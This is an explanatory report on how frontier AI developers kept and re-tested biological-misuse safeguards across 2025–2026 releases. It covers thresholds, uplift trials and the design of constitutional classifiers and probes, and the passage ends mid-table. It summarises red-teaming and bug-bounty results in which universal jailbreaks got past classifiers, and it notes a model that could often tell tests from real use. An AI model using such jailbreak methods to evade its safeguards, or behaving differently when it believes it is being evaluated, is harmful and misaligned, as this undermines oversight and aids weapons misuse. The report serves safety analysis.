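# How biological misuse safeguards were carried forward across frontier AI releases in 2025 and 2026

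## What are these safeguards, and what does it mean to carry them forward?

Biological misuse safeguards are the measures that an AI developer puts around a general-purpose model to keep people from using it to make a biological weapon. They include training that teaches the model to refuse, separate programs that read conversations and block dangerous ones, staff who review suspicious accounts, and security controls on the model's own files. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) switched on special versions of these measures between May and August 2025, and all three have released many models since. Carrying safeguards forward means deciding, at each release, whether the new model needs the same protection and whether protection built for an older model still works on it. Companies sometimes answer these questions with new tests and sometimes by assumption.

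### The threat model

The developers worry about a person with some scientific education and no weapons expertise who relies on a model throughout a long project. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which draws on talks with specialists from Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere, describes weapons work as something that takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and frequently has one or more steps where attempts get stuck. Most of the help a model could give would come over a long period and many exchanges. Anthropic therefore does not aim its special protections at single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent, although the protections often block those too.

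OpenAI reached much the same view in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. According to this one, an attacker would need weeks or months of persistent probing. OpenAI also planned for trained experts who want help with known biological threats. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) adds the hopeful corollary that the more exchanges a project takes, the more chances the developer has to notice it.

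A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use to an attacker whose project lasts months. The attacker needs a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on most questions in the field. It also has to leave the model competent, because some jailbreaks make the answers much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI both focused their safeguards mainly on universal jailbreaks.

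To judge how much help the models of mid-2025 could give, OpenAI gave seven biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, one without trained refusals. The experts thought it could considerably speed up graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Undergraduates would still lack hands-on skill and judgment, and the model still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back months of work and thousands of dollars. Google put similar questions about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to eight internal and seven external experts, who estimated that it gave substantial help with some parts of an attack compared with web search. These opinions about hypothetical attackers explain why the companies were uneasy and why none of them would say flatly that its model had become dangerous.

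### Why the safeguards wait for a threshold

Strong safeguards add computation to each request and block some legitimate biology, because the knowledge used to make a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge used to make a weapon. On a deliberately hard test set, about 35% of what OpenAI's monitor flagged was biology it should have allowed.

Developers tie their strictest protections to a capability threshold, a written description of the capabilities that would make ordinary safeguards insufficient. Below the threshold, Anthropic applies its baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which combines training to refuse dangerous requests with defences against opportunistic theft. At the threshold it applies ASL-3, which must withstand persistent misuse and capable criminal or terrorist groups. When it launched Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that its policy also requires ASL-3 if the company has not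 yet shown that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

Each company wrote its own threshold, and two of the three have since reworded theirs. Anthropic's original was CBRN-3, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risk, replaced it with a narrower threshold, called CB-1 in the company's system cards. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons. OpenAI uses the High capability level of its Preparedness Framework. Google uses a Critical Capability Level (CCL) called "CBRN uplift level 1", whose current wording dates from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September.

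| Threshold | Whom the model would help | To do what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (in force in 2025) | Individuals or groups with a basic science or engineering background | Obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | The same people; an undergraduate degree is the example | Get and deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
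| OpenAI, High capability | A novice | Create severe biological harm, using known threats |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 (until September 2025) | A "low-resourced actor" | Gain a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 (since September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios |

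The three companies' wordings differ in substance. Anthropic describes the attacker by education, Google by resources, and OpenAI as a novice, so a skilled biologist working alone with little money would count under Google's wording but not under OpenAI's High level. Google still includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which the CB-1 wording leaves out. OpenAI's category includes chemical threats, but the company bases its decision on biological tests because it considers the potential harm from biology more severe. Google compares its model with a world without generative AI, so its threshold is easier to reach than if it compared the model with rival chatbots.

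Google also has an alert threshold below the CCL. A Gemini model reaches it when its results on Google's "early warning" tests suggest that it may reach the CCL before the next risk assessment. Saying that a Gemini model has reached the alert threshold is therefore a weaker claim than saying that an OpenAI model is High.

No single test score is enough to decide any of these. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed pass marks with a requirement to argue that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold. Google based its judgment on Deep Think mainly on expert red-teaming (trying to draw harmful help out of a system to find its weaknesses) and the model's general ability. People can therefore honestly disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and disagreement becomes more likely as models approach it.

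### The layers of protection

The plan on Anthropic's (2026) policy page dates from October 2024, before the models that first used this design, and has four parts: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid repair of jailbreaks. The systems that the three companies launched in 2025 have roughly the same parts, along with refusal training and security for the model weights.

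Refusal training is the safeguard layer inside the model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with a weapon and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, meaning biology useful for both medicine and weapons. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the trained model without other safeguards responded safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not rate High. That rate is still far too low to stop someone who can try a hundred times.

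The remaining layers sit outside the model. A real-time classifier is an automated system that reads prompts and answers as they come and can cut them off. To build its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, permissible ones that come close to the threat, and plainly harmless ones. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models on them to block the harmful ones. When Claude Opus 4 launched, these classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic has since redesigned them. OpenAI's equivalent uses a fast filter for anything biological, followed by a slower reasoning model. Google disclosed less, mentioning only "model-level and system-level interventions" that it can update quickly.

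Account monitoring catches some of what gets through. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline, where speed matters less. These cannot stop an answer that the user has already received, but they can reveal a jailbreak. At Google, an automated process flags conversations for human reviewers, including weapons specialists, to read. OpenAI bans users who seek help with a biological threat, looks for people who come back under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. To test its enforcement process, the company fed it two days of red-team traffic, and its staff banned the active red-teamers. Biological misuse is also one of seven kinds of activity in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers real operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

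Trusted access lets a developer relax some of these safeguards for organisations it has vetted, because vaccine researchers and biodefence laboratories need answers that a classifier would block. Anthropic exempts some users from certain classifier actions, but keeps monitoring them and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on. In July 2025 OpenAI was still building its programme, which would give vetted customers detailed dual-use answers but keep blocking requests for weaponization.

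Bug bounties pay outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. Participants in OpenAI's programme must complete a series of steps with a single strategy, which is roughly what a real attacker would need to do. Bounties only help if developers fix the reported weaknesses quickly. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks of a discovery, partly by having a language model write many variants of the reported attack and training a classifier on them.

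All of these layers depend on security for the model weights, the huge set of trained numbers that make up the model. A thief could run stolen weights on other machines without any classifier or reviewer, and could probably retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for ASL-3. Staff need a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing traffic are intended to slow the theft of such a large file. Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop a state that targets the company specifically. Google reported that its security already matched level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, the level Google's framework recommends for this CCL.

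Safeguards outside the model are easier to carry forward than those trained into it. A developer has to train refusals into each model and check that the training worked, but it can apply an existing classifier, review team or bounty programme to a new model on the day of release.

### The first activations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. It had decided to strengthen protections before it had the final test results. After the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, showed some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, Anthropic resolved to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted them ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice. Opus 4 then clearly outscored Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that its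 behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it could not rule that out, and it kept open the option of returning to ASL-2.

Before launching Opus 4, the first ASL-3 model, Anthropic tested the ASL-3 classifiers on an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, in a bug bounty run through HackerOne. It then moved the classifiers to Opus 4.

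OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI treated it as High capability, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and that enough gains that each looked minor would eventually push a model over the threshold. OpenAI did not want to find out only afterwards which model had crossed it.

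Google's first biological alert came with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower, more deliberate version of Gemini released on 1 August 2025 only to subscribers of the $250-a-month Ultra plan (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). Google judged that the model knew enough about "certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the alert threshold, but that further study was needed to determine whether it had reached the CCL itself. Google added mitigations as a precaution. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a structured argument that the mitigations dealt with the risk.

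None of the three companies had established that its model was over the threshold. Anthropic's "ASL-3" and OpenAI's "High" were decisions made under uncertainty, although the labels sound like measurements. That uncertainty remains when a later model takes over the label.

### Four things a later model can inherit

An inherited safeguard is a protection that a developer built for an earlier model and applies to a later one, with or without changes. In practice, the term covers the earlier model's classification, the protective systems, the evidence that those systems work, and the exemptions from them. A later model can inherit any one of these without the others.

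The classification is the decision to treat a model as ASL-3, as High, or as close to a CCL. It is the easiest to pass on, because a developer can assume that a successor is at least as capable as the model before it. That assumption is safe for a larger successor but harder to apply to a small, cheap model that comes out later and scores somewhere in between. Google has a written rule for when an earlier risk assessment still applies, under which later versions of a model get a new assessment only if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance.

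The protective systems are the classifiers, monitors, review teams and security controls. A developer can promise to meet a standard without promising to keep the same systems. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers, and added that the specifics may change. This is sensible, since a developer that froze its classifiers in May 2025 would be defending only against the jailbreaks known then. But a later model under ASL-3 may be protected by quite different software from Opus 4, so someone has to check that its classifiers still meet the promised standard.

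That check is the evidence, and it is the part that carries over least well to a new model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began its attacks on OpenAI's safeguards with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the protections. Over four rounds it found seven universal attacks, which also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent until OpenAI patched them. Weaknesses in the old system were therefore a good warning about the new one, but finding none would have been much less reassuring, because the new model may have tools the old one lacked or may give competent answers under a jailbreak that garbled its predecessor's.

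OpenAI's novice trial has the same limit. People without biosafety training took written quizzes on making two dangerous agents, once with a search engine and other ordinary resources and once with ChatGPT agent also available, with its safeguards in place. The average score went from 44.7% to 50.5% on one quiz and from 37.8% to 36.9% on the other. OpenAI had sized the trial to detect a large effect and found none, so there could still be a modest one. Any reassurance from the result applies only to that model with those safeguards, and a successor would need to be tested again.

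Exemptions are the users, products and internal systems that a protection does not cover. Trusted access is an exemption that a developer grants deliberately and monitors. Other exemptions arise when traffic takes a route that the classifiers never covered. A new model on that route is also unguarded, regardless of what its system card reports about the main product. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models, from the first ASL-3 deployment in May 2025 until April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were both released during that period.

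## How did Anthropic decide which later Claude models get ASL-3 protections?

Since releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic has required ASL-3 protections for every model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, states this rule and lists which models meet the threshold and which do not. Anthropic compares new models with Opus 4 using automated evaluations, which need no human participants. Because the rule depends on general capabilities, the classification is almost automatic, and nobody has to show that a new model has dangerous knowledge of biology before it gets the protections.

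A retrained version of an existing model takes the classification of the model it came from. The most capable base model for Claude Gov, which is made for national security customers and refuses fewer requests, was Sonnet 4.5, so the version built on it is ASL-3. The most capable base for other fine-tuned models, including those customers train for themselves, was Haiku 4.5, so they stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic described the capabilities of both groups as "presumably similar" to those of their base models. That assumption is probably good for light retraining, but less so for a customer with a lot of specialist data.

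Uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They cost much more than automated tests, so Anthropic reserved them for models less capable than the best of the day, where the result could change which protections a model gets. A model stronger than Opus 4 gets ASL-3 protections whatever the trial shows, while a somewhat weaker one might or might not be safe at ASL-2.

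### Where Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 parted

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 together with Opus 4 and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic described a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

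| Help available | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. Both models were under 2.8. They were placed in different tiers because Anthropic's policy required it to rule out the need for ASL-3, and it judged one model's ratio of 2.53 too close to the limit to do so. The threshold of 5 did not affect the decision, and no model could have reached it in this trial, because the internet-only group scored 25% and a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4.

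The ratio for Opus 4 depends heavily on the internet-only group's average. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8, the group would have had to average 15%.

Anthropic did not define the ± figures beside the results, and the definition matters with groups this small. If they are standard deviations, which describe the spread among individual participants, a rough calculation with nine people per group gives a 95% range of about 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4's ratio and 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4's. Those ranges fit Anthropic's decision well, because Sonnet 4 is under the limit even at the top of its range, while Opus 4 could be on either side. If the figures are instead 95% confidence intervals for the averages, the ranges widen to about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and 1 to 3 for Sonnet 4, and the trial results alone are no longer enough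 to show that Sonnet 4 is under the limit.

The 21-point gap between the two Claude groups is more reliable because it does not depend on the internet-only group and holds on either reading. But it probably overstates the difference between the released models, because the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version that was likely less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, regardless of the help they had.

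Other tests supported the same conclusion, but left more doubt about Sonnet 4 than its label suggests. Two long virology tasks required the models to work through many steps with software tools. Anthropic treated a score below 0.5 as ruling out the need for ASL-3, a score above 0.8 as a sign that ASL-3 was needed, and anything between as a reason to investigate further. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72. Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, both between the two thresholds. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models and found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter.

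Two of the tests could not distinguish between the models. On 33 questions about biological weapons, each model beat the human experts on 17, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic also considered the human grading unreliable. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which combines text and images, Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the experts' average of 22.1%.

### The models that followed

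The table below shows how Anthropic treated each later model outside the Fable and Mythos 5 line. CB-1 in the third column means Anthropic treated the model as over the CB-1 threshold and applied protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

| Model | Released | Treatment | Main basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 | Small step from Opus 4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 | General capability |
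| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 | Less capable than Sonnet 4.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 | General capability; new expert trials for the next level |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | General capability; expert trials for the next level |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 | General capability |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | CB-1 | Automated tests and expert trials |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | CB-1 | Weaker than Mythos Preview |
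| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | CB-1 | No advance on Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 | Same treatment as Sonnet 4.6 |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1 | Five automated tests; comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Comparison with earlier models; expert red-teaming |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Three automated tests; comparison with Opus 5.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | CB-1 | Four automated tests; comparison with larger models |

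The February classification list does not name Opus 4 or Opus 4.1, but both fall under ASL-3 because the rule uses Opus 4 as its point of comparison.

Opus 4.1 was the simplest case. The policy then in force required a full new assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met that standard if its gain on automated tests in risky areas was equivalent to four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so it kept Opus 4's ASL-3 status. Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily.

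Sonnet 4.5 was the first model in Anthropic's mid-priced line to get ASL-3 protections. It scored 0.89 on the first of the long virology tasks, higher than both the earlier Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's decision on Haiku 4.5, its small and fast model, is the hardest to check. Anthropic left the model at ASL-2 because it was less capable than Sonnet 4.5, but under its own rule it should have compared the model with Opus 4. On the first virology task, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, much nearer to Opus 4's 0.83 than to Sonnet 4's 0.55. Anthropic said an uplift trial was worth the money for a model just below the threshold, but the February report contains this automated score for Haiku 4.5 and no trial score. The decision may well have been right, since 0.76 is still under the 0.8 threshold, but the published case for it is weaker than the case for Sonnet 4.

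For the larger models, Anthropic's human trials tested for ASL-4, the tier above ASL-3. The *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports a trial in which experts with PhDs wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, instead of an acquisition-planning trial. Anthropic considered ASL-4 ruled out if the protocols averaged at least 1.8 critical failures. The average was 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card in *Section 2*. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called keeping Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision" and noted that Anthropic was already preparing for ASL-4.

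### Borrowed results and worn-out tests

By February 2026, much of the evidence about ordinary attackers came from tests on other models. In the risk report, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6, the strongest ASL-3 model, with Sonnet 4, which it considered the strongest at ASL-2. Where it had not run a test on one of these models, or another model had done better, it used the highest score from another model. For Opus 4.6, the 63% on acquisition planning and the red-teaming findings came from Opus 4, and the 0.89 on the first virology task came from Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4, the score on that task came from Haiku 4.5 and the VCT score from Sonnet 3.7. The report also lists 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6 in the expert virology trial, the same figure that hugobowne's summary attributes to Opus 4.5.

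Taking the highest score is cautious when the models are similar, but it is less informative for the acquisition trial. The ratio of 2.53 measures how much an older, weaker model helped people, so for Opus 4.6 it is better read as a floor than as an estimate. Anthropic did not need a better number to assign ASL-3, but it would need one to estimate how much harm a person could do with Opus 4.6 after getting past its safeguards. The company acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about that harm for Opus 4 and all later models. It does not know enough about likely attackers, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

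Meanwhile, the automated tests were becoming less informative. Opus 4.6 scored 0.483 on VCT, more than twice the expert average, and Anthropic now reported that test only to track the trend. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice tasks about laboratory biology, Opus 4 had matched or beaten people on three of the four tasks Anthropic uses, and Opus 4.6 beat them on all four. Such tests have become less informative for other companies' models too. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of this kind had saturated quickly, although VCT was an exception at the time.

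The list of tests for Opus 5 no longer included LAB-Bench or the 33 weapons questions. Three automated tests for known biological weapons remained: the virology tasks, VCT and a test involving DNA synthesis screening. A saturated test can still confirm that a model is above the threshold, but it is much worse at ranking two models that are both above it. Anthropic's later decisions depended increasingly on such rankings.

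Relying on automated scores raised a further worry, because Anthropic's analysis suggested that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it did not write that it had noticed. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi added the qualifier "Yet" after agreeing with the company that this was not distorting the results much.

### From ASL labels to CB-1

Anthropic introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and applied it to all its models, including those already on the market. Earlier versions had defined each AI Safety Level by both broad goals and a specific list of controls. Anthropic dropped the lists, which it had come to find "overly rigid", and kept ASL-2 and ASL-3 as shorthand for weaker and stronger protections.

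In 2025, Anthropic used "ASL-3" to describe both a model's safeguards and its capabilities. It later adopted separate terms for capabilities, including CB-1, short for the first chemical and biological weapons threat model. The Opus 5 system card, for example, puts the model under "ASL-3 protections" while "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

Anthropic left out radiological and nuclear weapons when it replaced CBRN-3 with CB-1, because the main obstacle to making them is access to materials, whereas knowledge can speed up chemical and biological work much more. It still works with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risk. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it uses to meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53, still covers all four kinds of weapon (Anthropic, 2026).

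Anthropic also changed what it tries to prove. Under version 3, it recommends that any developer in the industry with a CB-1 model make a strong case that neither its products nor theft of its model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In February, Anthropic concluded that its ASL-3 models "potentially" reached the capability threshold but that its safeguards met the standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says that whether the model has crossed the threshold matters less once the safeguards are in place, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. Fourteen months after the launch of Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to be fully confident that any model passed CB-1.

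This is a sensible use of effort, but it makes the argument depend more on the safeguards. Anthropic's estimate of the remaining risk has also gone up. In February, and again for Opus 4.7 in April, it called catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By Sonnet 5, in June, it called that risk "low but not negligible".

### Comparing downwards from the strongest model

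Claude Mythos Preview, released to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3. It scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the virology tasks, narrowly ahead of Opus 4.6, and 0.574 on VCT, well ahead of Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it real-time classifiers and access controls at least as strong as the old ASL-3 ones.

In several later decisions, Anthropic compared the new model with a stronger one. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) argued that Opus 4.7 did not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, partly because it was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which had not reached it either. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no advance beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic treated Sonnet 5 the same way as Sonnet 4.6 for CB-1. It judged that Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people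 who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was unsure how much the model might speed up those who could.

By October 2026, Anthropic had reversed its reasoning about human trials. In February, it had reserved them for models below the frontier. When it released Haiku 5.5, it used only automated tests because, it said, the model was not at the frontier.

The two policies are consistent because the open question had changed. In early 2026, a small model might still have qualified for ASL-2, and a trial could help settle whether it did. Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5 or higher on four automated tests, and Anthropic simply treated it as CB-1. The standard for comparison had stayed at the level of Opus 4 while even the smallest Claude models improved. Only the CB-2 threshold was still in doubt, and it is hardest to rule out for the strongest models.

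Anthropic also changed the CB-2 threshold. In April it described the threshold as covering models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams with moderate resources. From Opus 4.8 on, a model has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that this is strictly harder to reach, and that the system card called the change a clarification although the policy itself called it a revision. The objection is sound, because a model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing any of the experts could have counted under the April wording but does not count under the new one.

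### Does a weaker model need less testing?

Anthropic argues that it can test some models less because a model no more capable than one it has already assessed is unlikely to produce a surprise. The strength of this argument depends on what the new model inherits.

The argument is strong for CB-1. If Anthropic already treats the older model as dangerous, the new one gets the same protections, and further tests could only support removing them. A mistake would add needless computing costs and block some biology questions, but it would not leave a dangerous model unprotected, provided that the classifiers work as well on the new model as on the old one. Checking that takes separate testing.

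For CB-2, Anthropic applies its finding that Mythos 5 is below the threshold to less capable models too. If that finding is wrong, all of those models have too little protection. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to the April wording's description of a model over the threshold.

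Uncertainty about an earlier model's assessment is a serious problem for later models with similar capabilities, but less so for much weaker ones. Anthropic judged Haiku 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in the skills needed for novel weapons, so it would probably stay under the CB-2 threshold even if the judgment on Mythos 5 was somewhat too lenient.

Anthropic gave Opus 5 no expert red-teaming and no uplift trial because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. The automated tests did not clearly show this. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on VCT, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 in every version of a test of predicting which altered virus shells would assemble. It was also modestly better at modelling and designing RNA sequences, a task that 57 skilled people had also attempted, though Mythos 5 was ahead on most measures of that task when both models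 could study graded earlier attempts.

To show that Mythos 5 was nevertheless stronger, Anthropic pointed to Opus 5's weaknesses on long projects, such as getting lost in checking its own work. It illustrated these with a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Neither of Opus 5's two runs delivered the full set, and one produced 17 unranked designs after abandoning part of the goal. The difference is striking and fits the pattern of the RNA results, but it comes from only three runs in total, with an early version of Opus 5. Partly on this evidence, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8, not the broader biology safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

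Two months later, Anthropic again concluded that a model, Opus 5.5, was below the CB-2 threshold, but this time it applied the broader safeguards anyway. Expert red-teamers had found the same weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2: the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers after relying on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the right background missed. Sonnet 5.5, released the same month as Opus 5.5, scored close to it on the three tests related to known weapons. Sonnet 5.5 got the narrower protections of Opus 5 because Anthropic estimated that it was no more capable than Opus 5 with novel weapons.

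## How did Anthropic change and re-test its classifiers between models?

Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025 with one classifier design, and by the end of that year it had a new design running on Sonnet 4.5's traffic. Each time Anthropic replaces its classifiers, the test results for the old ones may not apply to the new ones.

### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method. Its written constitution for chemical weapons, for example, permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. The permitted categories keep the classifier from learning to block chemistry in general.

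A helpful-only model then writes questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. Anthropic multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks, and has a model invent further attacks to train on. It also adds harmless conversations collected from contractors. Because the training data comes from the rules, Anthropic can change what the classifiers block by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

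The first design used two language models as classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's prompt. The output classifier checked Claude's answer as it was written, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the answer stopped. The output classifier had to work token by token because users see Claude's answers as they are written, and Anthropic cannot take back text they have already read. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also stops more harmless answers, such as help with homework.

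Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten test questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None of their 113 reports had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for it to be usable as a product. A later version, which was not the system tested in this human red-teaming, used smaller classifiers and a constitution for chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, and it cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

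According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past earlier classifiers on the first question of a public challenge, but only four answered all eight questions, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers for Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to refuse less, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. When Anthropic tested attacks that had worked in an earlier bounty, a previous system blocked 93.1% of them and the Opus 4 candidate blocked 98.3%. This is good evidence that the new classifiers block known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop people who adapt to them.

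Anthropic announced a pre-launch bug bounty in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The bounty and other red-teaming found several working jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for them.

### The redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation, which Anthropic developed in three steps and tested one step at a time. The original classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and further red-teaming showed that this was a weakness. Anthropic replaced them with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer alongside the prompt as the answer is being generated. This classifier was harder to get past but cost 50% more to run.

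To reduce compute, Anthropic added a lightweight classifier that screened every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a stronger classifier for a decision. Anthropic could make the first classifier oversensitive because its flags only led to a closer check.

In the final design, a linear probe does the first screening. As Claude processes each token, it produces a large set of internal numbers, called activations, which it would normally discard after use. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Claude has already done the expensive computation, so the probe costs almost nothing. In a month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, about 5.5% of conversations scored high enough to go to the external classifier, which is built from Haiku 4.5. For those, the system combines the two scores:

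final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In the team's tests, a probe combined with a classifier did better than two external classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score a conversation while it is still going on. A harmful conversation may begin with a page of ordinary chemistry, and training every position on the conversation's label would raise the scores for that page too. The team therefore gave each position a weight that grows exponentially with its score, so that training concentrates on the passages that look most harmful. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

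The probe makes the safeguards somewhat harder to carry forward. An external classifier works on text, but a probe trained on Sonnet 4.5 depends on that model's activations, so a model with different activations needs a new probe. Probes are quick to train, but the probe accounts for over half the weight in the final score, and red-teaming the old probe cannot fully show that the new one works.

### What the new design improved

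The comparison below counts "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Model guarded in red-teaming | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
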